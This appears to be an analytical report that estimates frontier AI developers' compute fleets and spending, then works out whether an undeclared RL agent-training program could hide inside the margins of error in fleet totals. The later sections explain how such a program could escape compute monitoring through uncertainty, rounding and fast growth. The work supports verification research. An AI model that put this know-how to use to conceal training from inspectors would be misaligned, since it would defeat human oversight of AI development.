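Epoch AI based its estimate of Anthropic's fleet on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI widened its error margins because OpenAI may be biased. It could check part of the figure against Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which was built for Anthropic and held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs elsewhere, so a total above 1 million H100-equivalents is plausible. The exact mix of chips has little effect on the estimate, which fell only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million when Epoch AI raised the assumed share of Trainium2 from 20% to 80% of the fleet's power.

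Anthropic's spending matches the memo's power figures less well. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, but its power in the memo was about three quarters of OpenAI's. If both fleets grew at a steady percentage rate through the year, OpenAI paid about $2.07 for each H100-equivalent hour and Anthropic about $1.38. Anthropic's custom chips are cheaper, which may explain part of the gap, and much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year. Epoch AI also says the two companies' spending figures may follow different accounting rules.

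The size of a fleet also depends on which chips are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI does not control. Epoch AI leaves these chips out, and including them could add up to about 25% to OpenAI's total. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run Anthropic's models for their own customers, but Epoch AI counts this compute because Anthropic pays for it. This compute made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's fleet in 2025.

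The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 16 million in operation worldwide. Even the smallest of the five fleets is very large compared with the RL runs that developers have documented. At its December 2025 size, OpenAI's fleet could supply 42 million H100-hours a day. At that rate, it would match the GPU-hours used for DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero in about five minutes, and would need about three days to match the 123 million GPU-hours that Grok 4's RL may have used. The intervals around the medians are also far wider than runs of that size, which limits what an outsider could learn from fleet totals alone.

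### Spending in 2026

The most recent evidence for 2026 is spending. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra. Over the first nine months it spent $18.808 billion, up from $4.381 billion in the same months of 2025. Josh You's Epoch AI article *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) puts the third-quarter rate at close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

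These sums are harder to convert into chips than those for 2025 because prices have changed. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices per GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year. Anthropic had also agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If the deal covered only Colossus 1, $15 billion a year would be $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent. The extra capacity in Colossus 2 lowers that price by an unknown amount, but Epoch AI still thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium.

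When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it confirmed that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Sacra puts the cost of this short-term compute at $5 billion, apparently for the third quarter alone, which would be about half of the quarter's compute bill.

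A rough estimate of Anthropic's fleet is still possible:

- Suppose the $5 billion bought compute at $3 to $5 per H100-equivalent hour, and the other $4.9 billion bought it at $1.38 to $2.07, the implied prices for 2025. Anthropic then had an average of 1.5 to 2.4 million H100-equivalents during the quarter.
- Suppose instead that the fleet had grown fourfold a year since December 2025, in line with spending. It would have reached 2.8 million by mid-August.

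The first method ignores infrastructure costs other than chips and any fall in long-term prices. Including those costs would lower the result, while including a fall in prices would raise it. A range of 1.5 to 2.8 million is probably as narrow as the public figures allow.

At its implied 2025 price, $50 billion would buy OpenAI an average of 2.8 million H100-equivalents over the year. If its fleet were growing fourfold a year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, the average would be 3.8 million, but OpenAI would have to be paying only about $1.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. In some outside forecasts from the spring, OpenAI and Anthropic each reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At the 2025 ratio of chips to power, that would be 4.5 to 5.5 million H100-equivalents each, and more with newer chips. These forecast year-end peaks should be higher than averages for the year or the summer, but Anthropic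 would need to grow very fast in the last months of 2026 to reach its figure.

The SpaceX deal also moved Colossus 1 from xAI's fleet to Anthropic's between December 2025 and late 2026. An outsider who counts chips by owner, or by which fleet they were in a year earlier, would assign several hundred thousand of them to the wrong company. Anthropic has committed a further $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, and plans to replace its short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available.

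### Research and serving customers

Developers divide their fleets between research and development (R&D), which includes all training, and inference, which in company accounts means running models for customers. RL rollouts are technically inference too, since a model is generating text, but no customer pays for them, so they presumably count as R&D.

The table gives the spending figures that Epoch AI collected for OpenAI and Epoch AI collected for three other developers.

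| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The most reliable figures are those for MiniMax and Z.ai, which come from documents the companies published before listing their shares in Hong Kong. OpenAI's figures come from papers it showed investors in September 2024, which journalists later saw, so the last quarter of that year is a projection. The papers gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure. R&D would have been $4 billion if the research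 cost was not spread, and $6 billion if it was spread over three years.

Anthropic's figures come from press reports in December 2025. Epoch AI calculated the inference cost from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%; the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, is the cost of serving customers. The two parts add up to the $6.8 billion that the press separately reported as Anthropic's total cloud bill.

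R&D fell to roughly half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Half of that year's $16.3 billion is about $8 billion, so spending on R&D compute still grew by over 60%. RL can therefore grow substantially even while R&D's share shrinks.

### Final training runs

Most R&D compute goes to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the developer never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

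To estimate what OpenAI spent on final training runs, Epoch AI listed the main models that the company announced between the spring of 2024 and March 2025, since a developer pays for training some months before it announces a model. For most of the models, Epoch AI estimated the training FLOP and converted it to dollars. It had better information about GPT-4.5's cluster than about its FLOP, so it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price per chip ($1.50 to $3). The middle of those ranges gives about 185 million GPU-hours and $390 million. GPT-4.5, which was not one of OpenAI's reasoning models, therefore accounts for most of the roughly $500 million that the company spent on final runs.

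The final RL runs were probably a small part of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year. Epoch AI did not know how much RL compute o1, o3 and their smaller versions used, so it assumed 1–30% of the compute of their base models. It put GPT-4o, the presumed base of the larger models, at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The final RL run for one of the larger models would then have used between 10²³ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, that run would have cost between about $600,000 and $84 million, or at most 1.7% of the year's R&D compute spending. The upper figure doubles at 5% utilisation, and OpenAI trained several of these models. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much RL was in the other 90% of that spending, where the company would have recorded its experiments.

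Denain and Wu followed the same procedure for the two Chinese companies. They matched four quarters of R&D compute spending with the models released over the same period shifted one quarter later. Where too little was published about a model, they used a range of FLOP totals. They then ran 50,000 simulations, varying utilisation, price and the uncertain FLOP totals.

MiniMax's high share depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%. This slightly understates the share, because the total still includes research on video. MiniMax's total is also uncertain. Denain and Wu use $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. If the nine-month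 figure is right, the twelve-month total was higher and the share of final runs was below 22.6%.

Denain and Wu had expected developers behind the frontier to spend a higher share of their R&D compute on final runs, because they can copy what works and skip many experiments. The evidence for this is weak. MiniMax fits but Z.ai does not, and with the video models excluded, MiniMax's share is close to those of the other two companies. All three companies, though very different in size, spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs, which is the more useful result.

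All three figures are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP would be larger. If OpenAI's experiments achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would have made up about 17.5% of FLOP and 9.6% of spending.

There is no comparable figure for a frontier developer in 2025 or 2026. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggests that final runs are still small relative to its fleet. Pretraining with 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which is 1–2% of the quarterly capacity of a fleet of 1.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If part of that compute were RL, the run would take more H100-hours.

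### Anthropic's filing and its July snapshot

Anthropic's Form S-1 is the first detailed account by a frontier developer of its own compute costs. The company had revised the filing three times by 17 November 2026, the date of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

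Anthropic spent most of the money on R&D and estimates that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). That puts the amount spent on serving customers at under $3 billion. If everything else was R&D, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on R&D compute in six months, compared with $4.1 billion in all of 2025. Its R&D share would also have risen from 60% to at least two thirds, while its revenue was growing very fast. OpenAI's R&D share had fallen a year earlier, so one developer's split between R&D and inference is a poor guide to another's.

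Anthropic had released a different kind of figure in September, in a snapshot published with its proposed measurements of AI development. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the company's R&D compute went to safety work and about 12% to AI-driven R&D, according to EconoTimes' summary, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). Nobody outside the company is known to have audited this first snapshot. Others, including Larsen and Dean in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), have since proposed regular disclosures with an independent auditor.

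Even a small percentage of a fleet this size is much more compute than the 512 chips DeepSeek used to train R1. If two thirds of a fleet of 1.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents was doing R&D that week, 12% of the R&D compute was 120,000 to 220,000 H100-equivalents, and 6% was 60,000 to 110,000.

The percentages also measure compute, not effort. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the 6% for safety research understates the work involved (reported in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Anthropic also estimated that by August its Claude models were leading about 26% of its AI R&D work, but that figure counts tasks and can't be compared directly with the 12%.

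A single week is also a short sample, and the shares could change considerably when a large training run starts or ends. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down.

Neither Nolan's report on the filing nor EconoTimes' summary of the snapshot gives a figure for RL, but both are short, and the documents themselves may include one. The known categories do not separate RL from other work. Anthropic could train a model by RL as part of safety work, AI-driven R&D or the remaining R&D compute, and all three would appear in the filing as R&D. The public figures for the first half of 2026 therefore set only an upper limit on Anthropic's RL spending, which is the whole R&D share of an $8.9 billion bill.

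## How large an undeclared agent-training program would be

Published accounts do not separate RL from other research, and there is no public example of an undeclared program to measure. A checker therefore has to estimate the size of such a program from its parts: the training run, its base model, the experiments that precede it, and the tasks and people the program needs.

### Chips for a single run

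The number of chips depends on the operations in the run, the speed each chip achieves and the length of the run:

chips = FLOP ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × utilisation × seconds)

The first number in the brackets is the H100's peak speed in operations per second. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 10% utilisation:

10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.10 × 7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 130,000 H100-equivalents

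That is 7.5% of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 and 11% of Anthropic's. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs a tenth as many chips, or 0.75% and 1.1% of those fleets. The table covers three run sizes and three levels of utilisation, both for these fleets and for fleets three times larger, which is an estimate for late 2026.

| RL compute | Utilisation | H100-equivalents for 90 days | OpenAI, end of 2025 | Anthropic, end of 2025 | OpenAI, fleet three times larger | Anthropic, fleet three times larger |
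|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5% | 2,600 | 0.15% | 0.22% | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10% | 1,300 | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 20% | 650 | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 5% | 26,000 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.50% | 0.73% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10% | 13,000 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 0.25% | 0.36% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 20% | 6,500 | 0.37% | 0.55% | 0.12% | 0.18% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 5% | 260,000 | 15% | 22% | 5.0% | 7.3% |
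| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10% | 130,000 | 7.5% | 11% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 20% | 65,000 | 3.7% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The threefold increase is based on spending. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is roughly triple that of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic's spending was growing about fourfold a year (You). Rental prices have risen, so tripling spending may not triple the number of chips. A threefold increase would also put Anthropic's fleet at 3.6 million H100-equivalents, well above the 1.5 to 2.8 million that its third-quarter spending suggests. The shares in the last two columns are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, especially for Anthropic.

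The two larger sizes, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, match proposed or existing legal thresholds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model, and since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, as 机器之心 reports. 10²⁶ FLOP would be very large for RL alone, since most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that for all their training. Grok 4's RL and Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 probably used somewhat more than 10²⁵. The smallest size, 10²⁴, is ten times the upper estimate for DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero together.

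Where a developer has published GPU-hours, a checker can calculate the number of chips needed without assuming a utilisation rate. DeepSeek's two reasoning models took 147,000 GPU-hours, which 68 chips could supply in 90 days. Over the same period, MiniMax's run would have needed 119 chips, and Grok 4's RL would have needed 57,000 if it used 123 million GPU-hours. The largest of these figures would be more than 800 times the smallest, although DeepSeek and xAI released their models only six months apart, so there is no typical size for an RL run.

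Utilisation could also be lower than 5%. At 3%, the bottom of the range that the evidence supports for large runs, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 433,000 chips, a quarter of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The length of the run affects the number of chips as much as utilisation does. Over a full year, the same operations need about a quarter as many chips at any one time, and over 30 days they need three times as many. The total in GPU-hours does not change with the length of the run, so it is the better unit for comparing a suspected program with a developer's records. At 10% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 281 million GPU-hours and 10²⁵ takes 28 million.

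### Declared and undeclared base models

The table covers only RL, which is the right figure if the program starts from a base model whose pretraining the developer has already declared. If the program needs its own base model, that pretraining is undeclared too. The assumption about the base model can change the result more than any other in the calculation.

OpenAI may have gone 18 months without needing a new base model for its major releases. Kourabi and Patel report that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that its gains over that period came from post-training alone. The nearly flat pretraining losses that Mowshowitz discussed are consistent with this.

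RL also adds capability with relatively little compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that training techniques differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute, and that reasoning training likely has higher marginal returns in current models. Some developers have used little RL. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro took under 5% as much compute as pretraining, and that Qwen, the model developer at the Chinese company Alibaba, was using around 5% in early 2026.

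The cost of adding pretraining depends on this ratio and on utilisation. Let P be the operations in pretraining and R the operations in RL. Total chip time, relative to RL alone, is then

1 + (P ÷ R) × (utilisation in RL ÷ utilisation in pretraining)

With RL at 10% utilisation and pretraining at 40%, the second bracket is one quarter. The result is as follows.

| RL relative to pretraining, in FLOP | Chip time with pretraining, relative to RL alone |
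|---|---|
| 1% | 26 times |
| 5% | 6 times |
| 10% | 3.5 times |
| 100% | 1.25 times |

An undeclared program that uses little RL is far smaller if it can start from a declared base model, because it doesn't have to include pretraining. When RL and pretraining use equal compute, starting from a declared base makes little difference to the program's size, because pretraining uses chips much more fully and so needs far fewer chip-hours than RL.

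Pretraining a base model with 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount Nesov guessed for Anthropic's Opus 4 models after the company's disclosure, would take 51 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Adding 10²⁵ FLOP of RL at 10% utilisation would take another 28 million. An undeclared program would therefore need 28 million H100-hours if it started from a declared base model, or 79 million if it also had to pretrain its own.

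A program that continued the pretraining of an existing model, as Cursor did, would need more compute than one that only ran RL but less than one that trained a new base model.

An old base model may not be enough for a program with frontier ambitions. Kourabi and Patel credit Anthropic, xAI and especially Google with significant gains from larger pretraining runs, and in scaling experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger model outperformed a smaller one while using a sixth of the RL compute. But a frontier developer normally has a recent, declared base model because it needs one for its products, so the RL-only case is more realistic. The case with pretraining applies mainly if the program needs a kind of base model that the developer has not declared, such as a much larger one.

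### Experiments behind the run

Developers run trials before a final training run, and a checker has to decide how much of that work to count as part of the program. In the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final training runs made up 9.6%, 12.3% and 22.6% of spending on R&D compute. If the same proportions held for an undeclared program, it would use between 4.4 and 10.4 times as much compute as its final run. These ratios are based on spending, so they apply better to GPU-hours than to FLOP.

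If the final RL run used 10²⁵ FLOP at 10% utilisation, the program would then take 124 to 293 million GPU-hours. Over a year, that averages 14,000 to 33,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.8–1.9% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and 1.2–2.8% of Anthropic's. With a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the program would average 142,000 to 334,000 H100-equivalents, or 8–19% of OpenAI's fleet and 12–28% of Anthropic's.

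The multiplier was designed for another purpose. It compares everything a company spent on R&D compute with what it spent on the final runs of all its released models, and much of the difference is unrelated to any particular run. For Z.ai it may also be too low, because the company's disclosed R&D figure leaves out hardware it owns. The scaling study by Khatri and colleagues provides an RL-specific check. Its largest run used just under a quarter of the study's GPU-hours, which gives a multiplier of about four. But the study was meant to compare methods, and a team that only wanted a good model might have run fewer comparisons.

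A program that reuses declared research could need far less compute. Denain and Wu argue that a company behind the frontier can save on experiments by following publications and rumours, studying a leading model's behaviour or training on its outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for such training. Even knowing that something is possible helps a follower choose what to try. The spending data support this argument only weakly, but an undeclared program inside a frontier developer would be much better placed than any follower, because its staff could already have the company's training software, settings from earlier runs and records of what failed.

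The multiplier might then be between one and two. It would probably be above one, because Khatri and colleagues found that some problems appear only in long runs. Changing the base model or type of task also usually means checking the settings again.

The case for the full multiplier is that new methods have to be found by trial. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes progress in AI software as a product of two inputs. One is labour, which covers thinking of possible improvements and programming the experiments. The other is the compute that the experiments need, without which nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

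progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Suppose a program has as many researchers as the developer's declared research but a tenth of the compute. It would progress at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of the declared rate, and would need 6.6 times as many researchers to match it. Other exponents could be chosen, but any formula of this kind implies that a small exploratory program falls behind unless it can draw on the results of a larger one.

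Experiments are also getting larger. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the total operations used to develop each one and the speed of the hardware. Among innovations that used significant resources, compute requirements doubled every year. RL may differ from pretraining, but it would be surprising if RL experiments had stayed small while the runs they prepare for grew.

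The right multiplier depends on what the program is for. If it applies a known method to new tasks, such as training an existing agent to do a different kind of work, most of the research is already done, and a multiplier of one to two fits. If it is looking for new training methods, four to ten is more realistic. A checker who doesn't know the program's aim has to allow for anything from one to ten.

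Together, the base model and the experiments affect a program's size more than utilisation does. A program that does 10²⁵ FLOP of RL on a declared base model, with no experiments of its own, needs 28 million GPU-hours. That averages 3,200 H100-equivalents over a year, or 0.18% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If the program also pretrains a base model with 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and runs all its own experiments, it needs 350 to 830 million GPU-hours. That averages 40,000 to 94,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.3–5.4% of the same fleet. The larger program uses 12 to 29 times as much chip time for the same final RL run.

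### Environments, processors and staff

Agent training also needs ordinary processors, because the virtual computers in which the agents work, called environments, do not run on AI chips. The number of processors depends on how many rollouts are in progress at once. Suppose a model has 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2.5, and each RL token takes 10 operations per active parameter. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then processes about 31 trillion tokens, or 310 million rollouts of 100,000 tokens each. If each rollout takes ten minutes and the run lasts 90 days, an average of 24,000 environments must run at once. A model with 450 billion active parameters would need only 1,700, because each token takes more computation and the same run therefore processes fewer tokens. Both numbers could be up to five times higher if the trainer discards most rollouts before learning from them.

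Kourabi and Patel report that developers such as Moonshot AI can run more than 10,000 environments at once, and Cursor has described running hundreds of thousands. At two processor cores per environment, 24,000 environments would occupy 48,000 cores. A few hundred large servers could supply these, a modest number for a company with more than a million AI chips. The ratio of environments to chips depends on model size, rollout length and how long the tools take to respond, so it varies too much for a checker to calculate one from the other.

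The tasks may be harder to obtain than the processors. More than 35 companies have begun selling RL environments, and some of them copy well-known websites so that agents can learn to use them. A copy often costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost about $6 million, while the computing time for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $56 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The developer can reuse the copies to train later models, so a program that used an existing collection might not need to buy any more.

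Programming tasks need even less purchasing, because a developer can produce them largely by machine. Kourabi and Patel describe a public collection, SWE-rebench, that starts from 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to code) in 30,000 public repositories and keeps those that solved a described problem and came with tests. A language model then writes instructions for installing each piece of software. The system runs the tests before and after the change, and accepts a task only if at least one test fails beforehand, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and nothing else breaks. About 21,000 tasks, or 5%, remain. DeepSeek used a similar number for V3.2, with 24,667 programming tasks from GitHub. Developers can also make tasks by planting bugs in working code, so the supply is not limited to problems that programmers have already solved.

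For work that software can't score automatically, developers hire finance professionals, doctors and lawyers through contracting firms to design tasks, write model answers and define success. The contracts typically last at least a quarter. Kourabi and Patel put the revenue of Surge, one of the larger firms, at close to $1 billion a year. They believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, while OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more overall and is building its own team. A program for coding agents could therefore need almost no outside suppliers, while one for agents that do legal or medical work would probably involve many people outside the company.

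Anthropic already uses thousands of RL environments, according to 机器之心's report on Kaplan's article. The environments for one more program would be a small addition to that number.

There is little public evidence on how many staff a program needs. The work includes maintaining the training software, building and checking tasks, and looking for cases where the model earns rewards without doing the task properly. Greenblatt's formula suggests that an exploratory program short of compute would need more researchers. But automation is probably reducing the number of people per program, since Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI R&D work, so a headcount from 2024 or 2025 would be a poor guide to current staffing.

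### Falling compute requirements

The calculations so far hold the size of a run fixed. In practice, better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They first combined the benchmark results into one capability score for each model. Then they related the score, C, to training compute, F:

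C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much the score rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, each trained by a single recipe, and took the average, 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of

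e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. A 90-day run at 10% utilisation would then need 22,000 H100-equivalents after one year and 3,600 after two, down from 130,000 now. If OpenAI's fleet also tripled each year from its size at the end of 2025, the program's share would fall 18-fold a year, from 7.5% to 0.4% and then to 0.02%.

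The estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama generations give central rates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues considered only the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of those with the highest scores, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

Other estimates are higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on AI risk, includes post-training. It fitted a line through models that had reached a given capability with less compute than any before them, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier study of pretraining had found a factor of about three. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1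 405B and Grok 3, and that these models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could then match them with far less compute, even if the best methods had improved more slowly. Without those two models, the commenter expected a result close to earlier work.

The table shows how much the choice of rate matters for a program that needs 130,000 H100-equivalents at the start.

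| Yearly reduction in compute | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (lowest estimate of Ho and colleagues) | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| 3 times (earlier work on pretraining) | 43,000 | 14,000 |
| 6 times (central estimate of Ho and colleagues) | 22,000 | 3,600 |
| 16 times (MIRI, lower) | 8,100 | 510 |
| 60 times (MIRI, upper) | 2,200 | 36 |

These rates probably don't apply to RL. Ho and colleagues measured total training compute, and their method counts the introduction of RL as an algorithmic improvement. GPT-4o has a capability score of 1.77 and o1 has 2.28. With k at 0.168, raising the score that much through compute alone would take about 21 times as much compute. If OpenAI used only a little more compute for o1, nearly all of that 21-fold reduction came from introducing RL, and a program that already consists of RL can't get the same reduction again. From o1 to o3, the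 score rose by a further 0.23, but OpenAI also increased training compute (probably RL compute) tenfold. Because the higher score came with more RL, this step doesn't show how much less RL would now be needed to reach o1's score.

RL probably needs less compute than it used to for the same result. Methods such as ScaleRL have helped, and rollouts should benefit from part of the fall in inference costs. Epoch AI estimated that these costs fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, but that estimate is in money, so it includes cheaper chips and lower prices as well as fewer operations. For RL, a threefold yearly reduction in compute is a cautious assumption and a sixfold reduction is plausible, but there is little support for higher rates.

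Algorithmic innovations may also help small runs less than large ones. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations give little advantage at small scale and more as training compute grows. In an invented example, a mixture-of-experts design saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues assumed the same yearly rate at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. If Davidson is right, a program expected to shrink from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP through these savings would lose part of them at the smaller scale.

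They also left out experiments and models trained on another model's outputs. If experiments come to take more compute while final runs take less, the multiplier for an exploratory program should rise. The program's total compute would then fall more slowly than its final run's, or not at all.

These savings apply to a fixed level of capability. A program that tries to keep up with the frontier has to use them to build better models. Ho and colleagues estimate that a developer with constant compute would gain about 0.3 points a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 for the frontier. A program of constant size would therefore keep improving but fall behind the leading models.

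For that reason, Anthropic's disclosure of its training totals worried some people who work on international agreements. On LessWrong, backslashN called it very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One proposed agreement, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter concluded that covert projects were easier than Plan A's designers had assumed.

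Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that the first version of Fable took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed in 2026 made pretraining about three times as efficient, so matching that model would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. Matching Fable 5.2 would take more. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining would occupy about 33,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, before any RL.

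## Whether an undeclared program would show in fleet totals

A fleet total is the number of chips a developer has, whatever they are used for. An undeclared program raises the total only if the developer adds chips for it. If the program runs on chips that would otherwise have served customers or run declared experiments, the total stays the same. To find such a program, an outsider would have to subtract the declared uses from the estimated total and check for leftover chips. No developer has published a complete list of uses, and even if one did, the remainder would be no more accurate than the estimate of the total.

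### The margin of error

Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, or from 28% below the median to 25% above it. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 10% utilisation takes about 130,000 H100-equivalents, or 7.5% of the median. If the true total were the median and OpenAI declared uses for every chip except those, the declared chips would total about 1.61 million, well inside the interval. The declared total would fall below the interval only if more than 492,000 were missing. At 3% utilisation, the same run would need 433,000, still too few to do that.

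A complete and honest declaration could also leave a gap. If the errors follow a bell curve, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 16% of the fleet. The estimate would then be at least 7.5% too high about one time in three, so an outsider who treated every gap that large as suspicious would often accuse developers that had hidden nothing.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 13,000 chips at the same utilisation, which is less than the possible error from rounding alone. OpenAI appears to have rounded its power figures to the nearest 0.1 gigawatt, so each could be off by up to 50 megawatts. At the end-2025 ratio of chips to power, that is about 46,000 H100-equivalents, or three and a half times what the run needs. Other inputs are even less certain. Apart from rounding, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's true power could be anywhere from 10% below the disclosed figure to 20% above it.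 It also assumes that other computing equipment could add anywhere from nothing to 35% to the servers' power draw.

The margin is much narrower for SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025, from 10% below the median to 14% above it. If the list of declared uses were exact, the larger run would show because it would take 21% of that fleet, but the smaller one would take only 2% and would not show.

### Growth

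OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, or 13% a month. At that pace, it gained 7.5% in two and a half weeks and 0.75% in less than two days. An outsider who misjudged by a few weeks when new chips came into use would therefore make an error as large as the program.

Estimates of when chips come online are often wrong by a few weeks. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the third and fourth buildings at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, were due in March 2026 according to building permits but were still not online in June. SynMax, which sells satellite-based monitoring, estimates the capacity of the site's first unit at 120 megawatts. If each of the two later buildings has about the same capacity, together they would add 200,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents. An outsider who relied on the permits would have counted those chips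 at least two months too early.

Counting chips from sales has the same problem because chips are installed some time after they are sold. Epoch AI puts this delay at 1.5 to 6 months. If OpenAI's fleet is growing threefold a year, the chips that Nvidia has sold for it but that are not yet running any program, declared or undeclared, equal 15% of the working fleet with the shortest delay and 73% with the longest.

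### What outsiders can see at a data centre

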